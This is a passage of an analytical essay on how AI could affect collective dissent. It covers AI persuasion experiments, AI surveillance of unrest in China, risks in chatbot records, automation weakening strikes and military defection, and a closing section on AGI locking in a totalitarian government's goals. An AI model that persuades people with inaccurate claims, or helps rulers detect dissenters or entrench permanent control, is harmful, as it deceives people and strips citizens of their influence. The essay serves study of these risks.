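An experiment in Saudi Arabia shows that beliefs about others can affect behaviour. For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) brought together 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30. They asked each man privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and how many others in the session he thought would agree. About 87% agreed, but on average the men guessed that only 63% of the others did.

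The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of those told the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the rest. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. The share of wives who had found such a job did not clearly differ between the two groups.

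This is strong evidence that a false belief about others was holding some men back, because chance decided who received the correction. The men went along with a rule that most of them privately rejected, which fits Kuran's account of preference falsification. But signing up for a job service isn't collective action, because each man could do it alone and his wife's job didn't depend on how many other men signed up.

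In the Hong Kong experiment, by contrast, students became less likely to march when they learned that more of their fellow students planned to, probably because they could stay at home and let the others march. A man in Riyadh who learned that others agreed with him had less disapproval to fear and no reason to rely on them to act in his place. Correcting people's beliefs about others should therefore help most where they fear disapproval, and it may backfire where they are tempted to free-ride.

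If true figures can change behaviour, false ones probably can too. AI summaries could give workers either, but none of the studies of AI discussed here measured whether AI had changed people's estimates of others' views. They measured what people themselves thought, whom they met or how they felt.

### Can AI change what people privately want?

AI could also change people's private opinions, which would remove dissent instead of hiding it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI model. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

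| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of research and coaching | 9.7 |
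| AI | An instruction to give information | About 13 |

AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. It wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views shifted, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People could hardly tell which persuaders had misled them.

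In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by 7 pence. So AI can change what people do as well as what they say. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations full of information were less effective at prompting political action, so AI may be less effective there too.

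These effects mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among the people who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

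A single conversation is therefore very unlikely to make a discontented worker permanently content. An assistant that people consult every day could return to a subject before the last effect had worn off, but it is unknown how much each additional conversation would add. The effect could build up, or people could get tired of being lectured. The participants in these experiments were also paid to spend a median of 14 minutes on each policy conversation, and few workers would give that much attention to a chatbot arguing against a strike.

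Organisers could use the same models, so a small union with no trained canvassers could hold a thousand conversations at once, unless the company behind the model decided which causes it could be used to promote. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such companies could gain influence even if every campaign had equal access to the same AI. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that the influence can spread beyond the person who used the chatbot. In its experiment with 83 people, chatbots with opinions changed participants' views and how they later talked to one another.

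### Has anyone measured a loss of the ability to organise?

None of these studies measures whether AI has made people less able to organise. Beacock and colleagues come closest to asking about power. Most of the daily users they interviewed felt more capable in their own lives, but few felt more able to influence society. A German actor and care worker said of AI's effect on society, "I can't stop it." The interviews recorded how 51 people felt in 2025 and didn't test what they could have done together.

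The other experiments mostly assigned individuals to use AI or give it up, while the people around them carried on as before. This limits what they can show about the ability to organise, which belongs to a group. As with the held-back strike call, one worker gains little by giving up her assistant if her colleagues keep theirs. The network experiment did assign whole sessions, but participants were never asked to do anything together.

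A suitable study would assign whole groups to communicate with or without AI and then give them something to organise. Researchers could recruit existing groups of about 20 people, such as sports clubs or the tenants of one building. For three months, half the groups would use a messaging app in which each member had an AI assistant to summarise and draft messages. The other half would use the same app without the assistant.

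The researchers would then tell three members of each group about an offer. If at least 12 members come to a set place at a set time, the whole group wins £1,000. If fewer come, each person who came loses £10 of their fee. Members would have to spread the news, judge how many others would come and decide whether to risk the money, and they could free-ride by staying at home. Before the meeting, the researchers would ask all members how many people they expected to come and whether they thought the others had heard about the offer.

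Such a study would be large but feasible. If 60% of the groups without AI succeeded, about 95 groups with AI and 95 without would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40% in the groups with AI. That is 3,800 people, fewer than took part in the persuasion experiments.

To find out whether a loss lasted, the researchers could remove the assistants and make another offer a month later. If the groups that had used AI then did as well as the others, the assistants had interfered only while people were using them. If they still did worse, they had probably lost some of their ties or their habit of relying on one another. A third set of groups could receive one shared summary that everyone knew the others had read, to test whether common knowledge made up for the harm. The test would still be much milder than real life, where people may risk prison rather than £10 and use AI for a generation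 rather than three months.

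## Can AI detect hidden dissent before it becomes public?

The rulers in Kuran's examples misjudged their subjects as badly as the subjects misjudged one another. Kuran recounts that in June 1978 the Shah still thought the demonstrators came from a fanatical fringe with little wider appeal, and that Nicholas II apparently believed until his last day in power that the movement against him was too weak to win. A ruler who recognized the threat could have made concessions, or arrested key opponents, while the opposition was still small. Sudden collapse therefore depends on the ruler's ignorance as well as the citizens'. AI could reveal hidden dissent to the ruler without revealing it to other citizens.

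### Kuran's prediction test

Kuran (1995), in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, argued that more revolutions will come as surprises because preference falsification is so common. He said a theory that accurately predicts future revolutions, including their timing, would prove him wrong.

The timing of a revolt is hard to predict. The sociologist Randall Collins, who had an article in the same issue of the journal, had argued since 1980 that the Soviet Union was overextended and would decline. He was right about the outcome, but his theory made predictions on a scale of decades, which is too imprecise to pass Kuran's test. After the Arab uprisings began, Kuran repeated in *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, published by Project Syndicate, that unforeseen revolts remain possible wherever repression keeps people from speaking openly.

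In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Kuran said that if people wore their preferences on their foreheads, we would easily see that they were about to topple the Romanovs. On this view, revolutions surprise us because we lack data on people's real preferences, and a good enough AI system might supply that data.

The sociologist Charles Kurzman argues in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?* that Iranians in 1979 were mostly confused and acted on their best guesses about what others would do. Those guesses could change quickly, in ways that neither participants nor observers could predict. If he is right, an AI that knew every private preference in Tehran could have told the Shah that he was in danger, but probably not in which week, because many people had not yet decided what they would do.

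Kuran's test also has a weakness when the forecaster is a government. If the police correctly foresee a revolt and prevent it, outsiders cannot tell the forecast from a false alarm. Publishing a forecast could also make it wrong. If people trust a prediction that the government will fall in March, they all learn that others expect it to fall, which could bring the revolt forward. A lack of successful public predictions is therefore only weak evidence that secret ones would fail.

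### How well can anyone forecast unrest?

Forecasters do fairly well at identifying countries at risk. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Jack Goldstone and colleagues, 2010) distinguished countries heading for civil war or a similar crisis from stable ones two years ahead, with over 80% accuracy. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (2026), a paper on forecasting roadblocks in Bolivia, describes a model by Hlatshwayo and Redl that uses hundreds of social and economic indicators to predict unrest a year ahead. Besides past unrest, the best predictors were food prices and the spread of mobile phones. Hlatshwayo and Redl reported in 2021 that the model was right about two-thirds of the time.

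Such accuracy is less useful than it sounds when the event is rare. Suppose mass protest brings down a government in one of every 100 country-years. In 1,000 country-years, a model that catches 80% of these cases and wrongly flags 20% of the others would raise 8 correct alarms and 198 false ones.

Peaceful uprisings, which are closest to the cases Kuran studied, seem especially hard to foresee. Erica Chenoweth and Jay Ulfelder tested several theories of why they begin in *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?* (2017). Forecasts for 2011 and 2012 based on those theories had mixed results.

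Forecasts for the next few days can use more recent evidence. *From Seasonality to Semantics* describes a system that predicted protests in Latin America from surges in Twitter activity. This works when people prepare for a protest in public, so the dissent it detects is no longer hidden.

*A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) reports a model that explained nearly 65% of the variation in the next day's protest activity. Recent state violence was the best predictor. But the model covered an uprising that was already under way, when one day's protests are a good guide to the next, so it could not have been used in June to predict that the uprising was coming.

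Large language models can read far more news than a human analyst, but more news does not always improve their forecasts. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) reports that the models' accuracy varied greatly with the subject and wording of a question. News articles improved forecasts on some subjects and made them worse on others, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours and recent events. Newer models may do better, but a forecaster in the first days of a revolt would face both rumours and sudden changes.

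Public forecasts rely mostly on public data, however. A government can also use police files, travel records and private messages.

### What surveillance has done for China's government

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that AI helps a ruler control unrest. It combines 9,267 reports of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with 28,023 contracts that police and other security agencies signed with facial-recognition companies. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, security agencies' AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

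The researchers used weather to test whether these purchases worked, because police buy more AI where they expect trouble, which would skew a simple comparison of places with more and less AI. On days when unrest broke out elsewhere in China, local weather affected whether it also broke out in a given area. The researchers checked whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect where police had already bought more AI.

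A one-standard-deviation increase in police purchases of AI reduced the effect of favourable weather on protests by about a quarter. The reduction was at least half when police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, although cameras alone had no detectable effect. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either, so the result probably does not just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

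The estimate for AI without cameras is not very secure, because it met only a loose standard of statistical significance in two of the four versions of the analysis. The police also chose where to buy AI, although they did not control the weather. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as boycott threats. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

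Their results show that AI can suppress dissent, but offer little evidence on whether it can detect hidden dissent. Facial recognition identifies people who have already appeared in public. It can deter others by making them easier to punish, which raises their thresholds for joining a protest, but the police still don't learn what those people privately want. The agencies also bought most of the extra AI after unrest, so they do not seem to have anticipated it.

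Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that a ruler who cannot tell militants from moderates has to keep everyone fairly content with welfare and public services. If surveillance can identify the militants, the ruler can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that reached different Chinese counties at different times. It linked population records to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, for example, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. A later phase added street cameras.

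Counties where the first phase was complete raised their spending on police and courts by 11.6% relative to other counties, or by 3.6% under a more cautious method. In counties that tried out the cameras, the number of political prisoners nearly doubled relative to other counties, though from an average of only 0.13 a year per county. Welfare spending grew more slowly where the system was in place, as Xu's theory predicts.

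But most of these prisoners had already spoken out or begun to organise. In Xu's data, 82% of the arrests were for political offences such as speech, association or spreading information. The system may have helped police find such people, but that is easier than finding people who had said nothing.

By 2017 the difference in political prisoners had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or people may have learned to hide from surveillance. His data cannot show which is true, although the two explanations have opposite implications for a future revolt.

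Surveillance can also provoke the dissent it is meant to prevent. In *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, Hager and Krakowski (2022) found that communities in communist Poland were more likely to protest where secret police officers were active, though they committed less sabotage. Hager and Krakowski attribute the protests partly to anger at being watched.

Theorists disagree about which effect is stronger. In Nandong's model, from *State surveillance and collective dissent*, surveillance creates fear but can also help citizens coordinate when they have access to public information. The model in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) accounts for how technology helps protesters, but still suggests that technology may strengthen authoritarian control.

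### What people tell chatbots

Chatbot records could reveal more than a camera, because people ask chatbots questions that they would not ask in public. A worker in the invented factory might never tell a colleague that he wants to strike, but he might ask his AI assistant whether he could lose his job for striking. If 300 of the 500 workers ask something similar, the company that runs the assistant has learned how widespread the interest in striking is, which none of the workers knows. The company could tell all the workers, which would help them organise, or tell their employer.

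Some evidence suggests that people are more open when they think no human is listening. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk about their mental health to an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed that a computer controlled the interviewer were less afraid to disclose things, and showed more sadness, than those who believed that a person did. The experiment was not about politics, but it suggests that this openness depends on people believing that no human is listening, and surveillance could destroy that belief.

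A question is also weaker evidence of dissent than a confession. A student, a journalist and a worried mother might all ask what happens to people who attend an illegal march. A system that treated them all as militants would often be wrong, but it could still detect that such questions had tripled in one city since last week.

Governments can obtain these records if the law or the provider allows it. Deleting a conversation may not protect its author, since in 2025 an American court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. Some governments are also interested in using AI to watch for protest. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users described a social media monitoring tool and claimed to have used it to send Chinese security services reports on protests in the West. But that tool read public posts. There is no good public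 evidence that any government has foreseen a protest by reading what people told a chatbot.

### Why the data may mislead rulers

In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe described what he called the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to tell him what they dislike, so a powerful ruler cannot know how much of his support is real. Wintrobe thought this was why dictators pay for loyalty as well as using force.

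AI can infer some political views from behavior, but it needs examples of people whose views are known. Michal Kosinski and colleagues showed in 2013 that Facebook likes could distinguish Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases. Their model could learn from Americans who had openly stated their party. A dictator doesn't know who his secret opponents are, so he would have to train a model on the people his police have caught, who may differ from those still hiding.

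In *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*, the political scientist Eddie Yang studied AI models that censor Chinese social media, a task related to detecting hidden dissent. The models were less accurate the more censorship and repression had affected their training data. They did worst in a crisis, when people began to say things they had previously kept to themselves. More data of the same kind did not easily fix this, but text from freer societies helped.

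Foreign text helps, so the argument is somewhat weaker for current large language models, which are trained on text from all over the world. They can probably recognise sarcasm about a president even where nobody dares to publish it. But they still cannot learn much from a clerk who writes only praise, and Yang's evidence is about recognising forbidden posts, not finding people who might protest.

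Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue more broadly in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI will reinforce an autocrat's mistakes because he lacks the elections, free press and open criticism that help democracies notice theirs. If the police believe that migrant workers are the main threat, for instance, they will watch migrants more closely and find more offences among them. A model trained on the results will then recommend watching them even more, while discontented engineers go unnoticed.

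Officials may also introduce errors. Xu notes that the careers of Chinese county leaders depend on keeping their counties calm. These leaders therefore have a reason to adjust an AI system until it reports little discontent, just as their predecessors had a reason to write favorable reports.

People also change their behaviour when they know they are being watched. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell suddenly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the American government. Reading those articles was legal, and people have much more reason to be careful where asking the wrong question can lead to prison.

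Punishing the dissent that AI detects can make the remaining dissent harder to detect. Suppose 60% of citizens are privately discontented, and half of them say so to their AI assistants. The government then measures discontent at 30%. It arrests some of these people, others hear about the arrests, and soon only one in ten discontented citizens still speaks freely to an assistant. Measured discontent falls to 6%. The government may conclude that the arrests worked, although the true figure is still 60%, or higher if the arrests made people angry.

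He could correct the figure if he knew how honestly people were speaking. But he would also see 6% if only 12% were discontented and half of them spoke freely. He has the same difficulty as a citizen who does not know how much dissent a filter hides.

A government can slow this loop by hiding its surveillance. Xu points out that less visible repression gives people less reason to conceal their views. Secrecy also reduces the public backlash and damage to a leader's reputation that the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Dictator's Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders' Choices* attributes to digital repression. But a government that wants people to keep talking freely has to ignore much of what it hears, because each arrest after a private conversation warns others.

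The loop is also weaker for behaviour that people cannot easily change. A worker can stop complaining to his AI assistant, but he still has to travel to work, carry a phone and see his friends. Records of who meets whom may therefore stay useful long after people stop saying what they think.

### Does knowing about dissent stop it?

A ruler might know that many people are discontented, know which of them will act first, or be able to stop those people when they act. These three advantages have very different effects on a cascade.

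Researchers can measure overall discontent without AI by using a list experiment. They show half the respondents a list of harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I support the ruling party." If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.5, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell which ones. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). When asked directly, more than 90% of respondents said they supported the Communist Party, but in the list experiments support was between 50% and 70%.

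A ruler with such a figure can raise wages or drop an unpopular policy, which may prevent a revolt. The figure alone does not stop anybody from protesting, and it is little help in predicting when a protest might grow. As the earlier ten-person example showed, two societies with almost the same average threshold can end up with 10% of people in the street in one and 90% in the other.

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had informers inside many opposition groups. Counting part-time informers, it had one collaborator for every 80 to 160 inhabitants, depending on the region. On 31 August 1989, its head, Erich Mielke, asked his commanders whether a revolt like that of 17 June 1953 was about to break out. One of them assured him that it was not, and that they were there to prevent it. The first Monday march in Leipzig took place less than four weeks later.

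Better information about individuals might have helped, because removing one person can sometimes stop a cascade. In the ten-person society with thresholds of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, arresting person 2 leaves person 1 protesting alone, since person 3 needs to see 20%. But if persons 2 to 9 have thresholds half as high, person 1 is enough to bring out person 3, and turnout still reaches 80% without person 2. To stop the protest, the police would have to arrest person 1 instead, and somebody with a new grievance could take his place the next day.

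In a real city the police would also make many mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of a million residents are willing to protest alone. An AI system that identifies 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would list 900 people willing to protest alone and 9,990 others. Arresting everyone on the list would give thousands of families a new reason to hate the government, and the 100 willing protesters it missed might be enough to start a protest. Watching or warning the people on the list would be easier, and might work if most of them were easily frightened.

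Force can stop a cascade even after it has become large and public, as it did in China in 1989 and Iran in January 2026. But this works only if soldiers and police obey, a limit that AI may remove by replacing them. A government with reliable forces doesn't need to know much about what people privately want, although early warning would let it use less violence.

Accurate information about dissent could even be dangerous to a government, because a ruler needs other people to help him read and act on it. If an AI system reports that 60% of the country wants him gone, the analysts, ministers and generals who see the report learn how weak he is. If they read it at the same meeting, each of them also knows that the others know.

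## Would a sudden return of coordination still give people influence?

When the filter failed in the ten-person society, nine people came out to protest. The model ends there and does not cover why a government would give in to them. In past revolutions, rulers usually fell because they could not do without the people who had turned against them. If AI could do those people's work, a population that recovered its ability to organise might have little left to bargain with.

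### What a mass movement can withhold

In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin and installed a civil servant, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor. The army refused to fight them, but workers across Germany went on strike and senior officials would not carry out Kapp's orders. He could not govern, and he gave up after four days.

Strikes did similar damage in Iran in late 1978. Khomeini wanted them to make the opposition look large, but they also cut oil output from nearly 6 million barrels a day to less than 2 million at times, and oil paid for most of the Shah's government spending.

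How hard strikers are to replace often matters more than how many there are. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) describes a strike by Hong Kong hospital workers in February 2020, called because the government would not close the border with mainland China during the pandemic. The government then shut all but three of its border checkpoints. The same number of striking shop assistants would probably have achieved less.

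Workers whose employers deduct income tax from their pay would find it harder to refuse to pay taxes than to strike. Refusal can still work against a tax that people pay themselves. Millions of Britons did not pay a new flat-rate local tax in 1990, and the government announced the following year that it would replace the tax.

A government that is ready to use force can survive much of this, so its soldiers and police matter most. They also have a coordination problem. A soldier who refuses alone to fire on a crowd may face a court martial, but a commander can hardly court-martial a whole regiment. Each soldier who sees a large crowd can infer that the government might lose, that his relatives may be among the protesters, and that other soldiers probably have the same doubts. A cascade among citizens can therefore start another among the people sent to stop it, as it did in Petrograd.

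### How often mass movements win

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared peaceful and armed movements from 1900 to 2006 and concluded that nonviolent campaigns had been more than twice as effective. Chenoweth later extended the data to 2019, counting 628 campaigns that tried to overthrow a national government or win territorial independence, 565 of which had ended by that year.

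| Outcome, 1900–2019 | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

A campaign counts as a success if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak. Chenoweth's explanation is that peaceful movements attract more people, from more parts of society, and so have more ways to win over the people the government relies on. In Serbia in 2000, security forces ignored orders to shoot at demonstrators. In South Africa, many white business owners came out in support of the movement against apartheid after strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019), Chenoweth ranked such shifts of loyalty second only to large, varied and sustained participation among the things a nonviolent campaign needs.

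*Why Civil Resistance Works* found that defections by security forces raise a campaign's probability of success by 60 per cent, according to E-International Relations' review of the book. That figure probably overstates the effect of defections, since soldiers are more likely to abandon a government that already seems to be losing.

The advantage of nonviolence is in dispute. Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed the original data in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* They report that the book misstated some results in favour of its argument, and that other results change under modest and reasonable changes to the statistical model. They conclude that the data give no clear basis for thinking nonviolence is much more effective than violence, though they do not claim that it backfires. Their criticism weakens the argument here less, because a government whose soldiers have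 left it is in serious trouble whether or not peaceful methods are better at producing defections.

Both nonviolent and violent campaigns have been failing more often. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded more than 40% of the time from the 1960s until about 2010, and up to 65% of the time in the 1990s. Since 2010, they have succeeded less than 34% of the time, and violent campaigns 8%. Chenoweth and Shay's *Updating nonviolent campaigns* dates the start of the nonviolent decline to 2001. The *Nonviolent Action Lab*, Chenoweth's research group at Harvard's Ash Center, reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. That figure covers only movements with that aim, so it does not show that the success rate for nonviolent campaigns has since dropped from 34% to 10%. Chenoweth's own count ends in 2019, so it misses the governments that fell in Bangladesh and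 Nepal and those that survived in Belarus and Iran.

Governments may have learned from earlier revolutions. Waging Nonviolence (2017) reports Chenoweth's suggestion that they had become better at keeping elites loyal, dividing opposition movements from within and defending their legitimacy in public. By 2020 Chenoweth put more weight on changes in the movements. Average peak participation in campaigns fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% since 2010. Recent campaigns also rely more on street demonstrations than on strikes, and more than half have had violent fringes, up from about a third.

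Chenoweth also blames organising through social media, which can draw a crowd at short notice but leaves a movement poorly equipped to plan, negotiate or keep up the pressure. A population that suddenly regained the ability to coordinate would have the same weakness, probably to a greater degree. But Lohmann found that protest in East Germany was stronger when it was less organised. Both findings can be true if organisation matters little for bringing people out but a lot for what they can do once the government refuses to leave.

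### Syria in December 2024

Bashar al-Assad's government survived the peaceful mass protests of 2011 by shooting at protesters, and then more than thirteen years of civil war, before it fell in twelve days. On 27 November 2024, rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group that ruled part of north-west Syria, attacked government positions near Aleppo. They took the city within days, Hama on 5 December and Damascus on 8 December, and Assad fled to Russia.

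There was some hard fighting around Hama, but many soldiers took off their uniforms and went home. Their pay had become almost worthless. Assad ordered a 50% rise for career soldiers on 4 December, which was far too late. His foreign protectors could not make up for the army's weakness, because Russia was busy in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for him.

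Unlike protesters in a cascade, the rebels had weapons, territory and commanders, so they did not depend on thousands of strangers guessing one another's intentions. They also did not need to communicate through channels that Assad controlled. Most of the civilians who filled the streets of Damascus came out after the army had gone.

But something very like a cascade did happen among the soldiers. Each city that fell gave the next garrison another reason to expect that nobody else would fight, and Assad could not hide the loss of Aleppo from his troops. Soldiers only had to decide that the government was not worth dying for, which they could do without sympathising with the rebels or even having a strong opinion of the government.

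An army of machines would not make that decision, but it could still run out of ammunition, spare parts or foreign suppliers. Assad's dependence on other countries contributed as much to his fall as his soldiers' indifference did.

### When AI can replace the people who withdraw

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways human security forces restrain a government. If a government does too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Soldiers and whole units can also refuse particular orders. Automation would weaken both restraints, just as using AI workers would weaken strikes and taxing AI profits would weaken tax refusal.

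People would begin to lose influence well before AI had replaced everybody. Suppose the employer in the hypothetical factory gives in when output falls by 60%, and each worker produces an equal share of whatever AI does not.

| Share of output that AI produces | Share of workers who must strike to win |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 30% | 86% |
| 40% | 100% |
| 50% | No strike is large enough |

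In the middle rows, a strike can still succeed, but more of the workforce must join, and each worker has less reason to expect that enough others will. Partial automation therefore makes workers harder to organise even if nothing interferes with their messages.

The example assumes that AI's output does not depend on the workers. Where people do the few tasks that AI cannot, a strike by a small group may stop all output, so that group would become more powerful for a time. Similarly, in one simplified model in the paper, wages grow at first as automation advances, then collapse before it is complete. Judging by income, people in general are still far from dispensable. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received around 60% of American national income for more than a century.

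Soldiers could lose their influence earlier than workers. Suppose a government needs 10,000 soldiers to hold its capital, and only one in ten would fire on a crowd. Those 1,000 cannot hold the city alone, but they could if drones let each of them do the work of ten, even if the other 9,000 refused. The government would need only enough equipment to rely on its most loyal people, rather than robots that obey every order.

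Some rulers already get part of this effect by choosing whom they recruit. Bahrain has a Shia majority, but its Sunni monarchy staffs the security forces mainly with Sunnis, many of them from abroad. When mass protests began in 2011, those forces crushed them with support from Saudi and Emirati troops.

Citizens would also have less power to influence the state by withholding taxes. If most revenue came from a handful of AI companies, their owners could threaten to withhold it, as citizens once could. The state, in turn, could threaten to withhold payments from people who lived on them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution, the obvious remedy for lost wages, would give the state economic leverage over its citizens.

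### Do oil states support the argument?

No country has yet replaced its workers and soldiers with AI, so Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear to rentier states, which live largely on outside income such as oil revenue. They argue that people who pay little tax participate less in politics, and that oil money lets a government buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups. Research on oil states supports some of these claims.

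Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Low taxes, generous spending and larger security budgets seemed to be part of the reason. Benjamin Smith's *Oil Wealth and Regime Survival in the Developing World* (2004) found that governments with oil lasted longer and faced fewer protests and civil wars, even after accounting for repression.

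In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute the usual conclusion. Comparing oil states with other countries can mislead, because a country may have been authoritarian for reasons that predate its oil. They followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them less democratic and, if anything, made them more so.

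Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that Haber and Menaldo's long view mixes two eras. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then nationalised the industry and took the money themselves, and Andersen and Ross find that oil has been an obstacle to democracy only since then. Their reply is reasonable and fits the argument about AI, which depends on who receives the income, but it leaves fewer decades of evidence.

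Oil may even help democracy in some places. Thad Dunning argues in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that where wealth is very unequal, oil revenue can make the rich less afraid that voters will tax them, and so less hostile to elections. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one.

Iran is the strongest counterexample to the idea that oil money makes a ruler safe. It was the main example in Hossein Mahdavy's 1970 paper that made the idea of a rentier state well known. Nine years later its government fell, partly because oil workers went on strike. The Shah depended little on his subjects' taxes, but he still needed their labour and his conscripts.

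Qatar and the United Arab Emirates come closer to the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because foreigners make up almost nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work. Citizens have little political power but receive generous benefits. So people who lose economic importance can still be provided for, at least while rulers see them as their own people and want their support. Foreign workers, whom the authorities can deport, have far less protection.

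The research as a whole makes it plausible that an independent income helps rulers resist pressure. It cannot show what happens when rulers also stop needing workers and soldiers, because oil has never freed any ruler from needing them.

### Could such a government last for ever?

A government that no longer needed its people might still collapse for other reasons. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan considers what could prevent such a collapse. Totalitarian governments try to control every part of life, and the worst of them did not last long. Caplan asks whether such governments are inherently short-lived or whether this was just luck.

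Caplan suspects luck had much to do with it. In the extracts in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, he points out that Hitler's government ended in military defeat, while the Soviet Union and China became less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. To last, a totalitarian government therefore has to produce successors as committed as its founders. But if freer countries exist, it must also learn from them to keep up, which exposes future leaders to ideas that may weaken their commitment. He concludes that the greatest dangers are political movement towards a world government, which would have no rivals to learn from or fear, and technology that solves the succession problem.

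80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains how AI might help with succession. A dictator could put an AI system in charge of the army and the surveillance network, with instructions to keep pursuing his goals after his death. AI might also ease Caplan's dilemma, since a state whose AI did its research would have less need to send its future leaders abroad.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that this is possible. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all the mental work that people do. Human institutions drift because their members die and the next generation interprets the rules differently. A digital system can prevent such drift in the information it stores by keeping many copies, comparing them and correcting any that have changed. An institution run by AGI could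 store the original AI systems along with its goals, and restart those systems whenever a dispute arose about what the goals meant.

They argue that if such an institution also had overwhelming power and no serious rivals, it would be technically feasible for it to pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. This assumes that developers can make an AGI reliably pursue the goals they choose. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, an earlier supporter of the general idea calls his own main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and refers readers to informal notes by Riedel.

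Succession looks harder to solve once somebody has to write the AI system's instructions. A ruler who makes them unchangeable cannot correct his mistakes and has to trust a system he can no longer overrule. If he leaves a way to change them, his heirs and officials can fight over that power when he dies. Most rulers would probably keep the power to change the instructions for life, leaving the problem to their successors.

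Splits within the elite also endanger dictators more than crowds do. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings only 32. Replacing officers with machines would leave fewer people able to stage a coup, but the engineers who maintained the machines, or the company that built them, might be able to stage one on their own. The new ruler might be no better for ordinary people.

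Foreign rivals could end a locked-in government by war, or weaken it by showing its officials that other countries do better. They can do this only while no state is far enough ahead to dominate the others. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that somebody has already solved the problem of foreign rivals, which may be the hardest problem of all.

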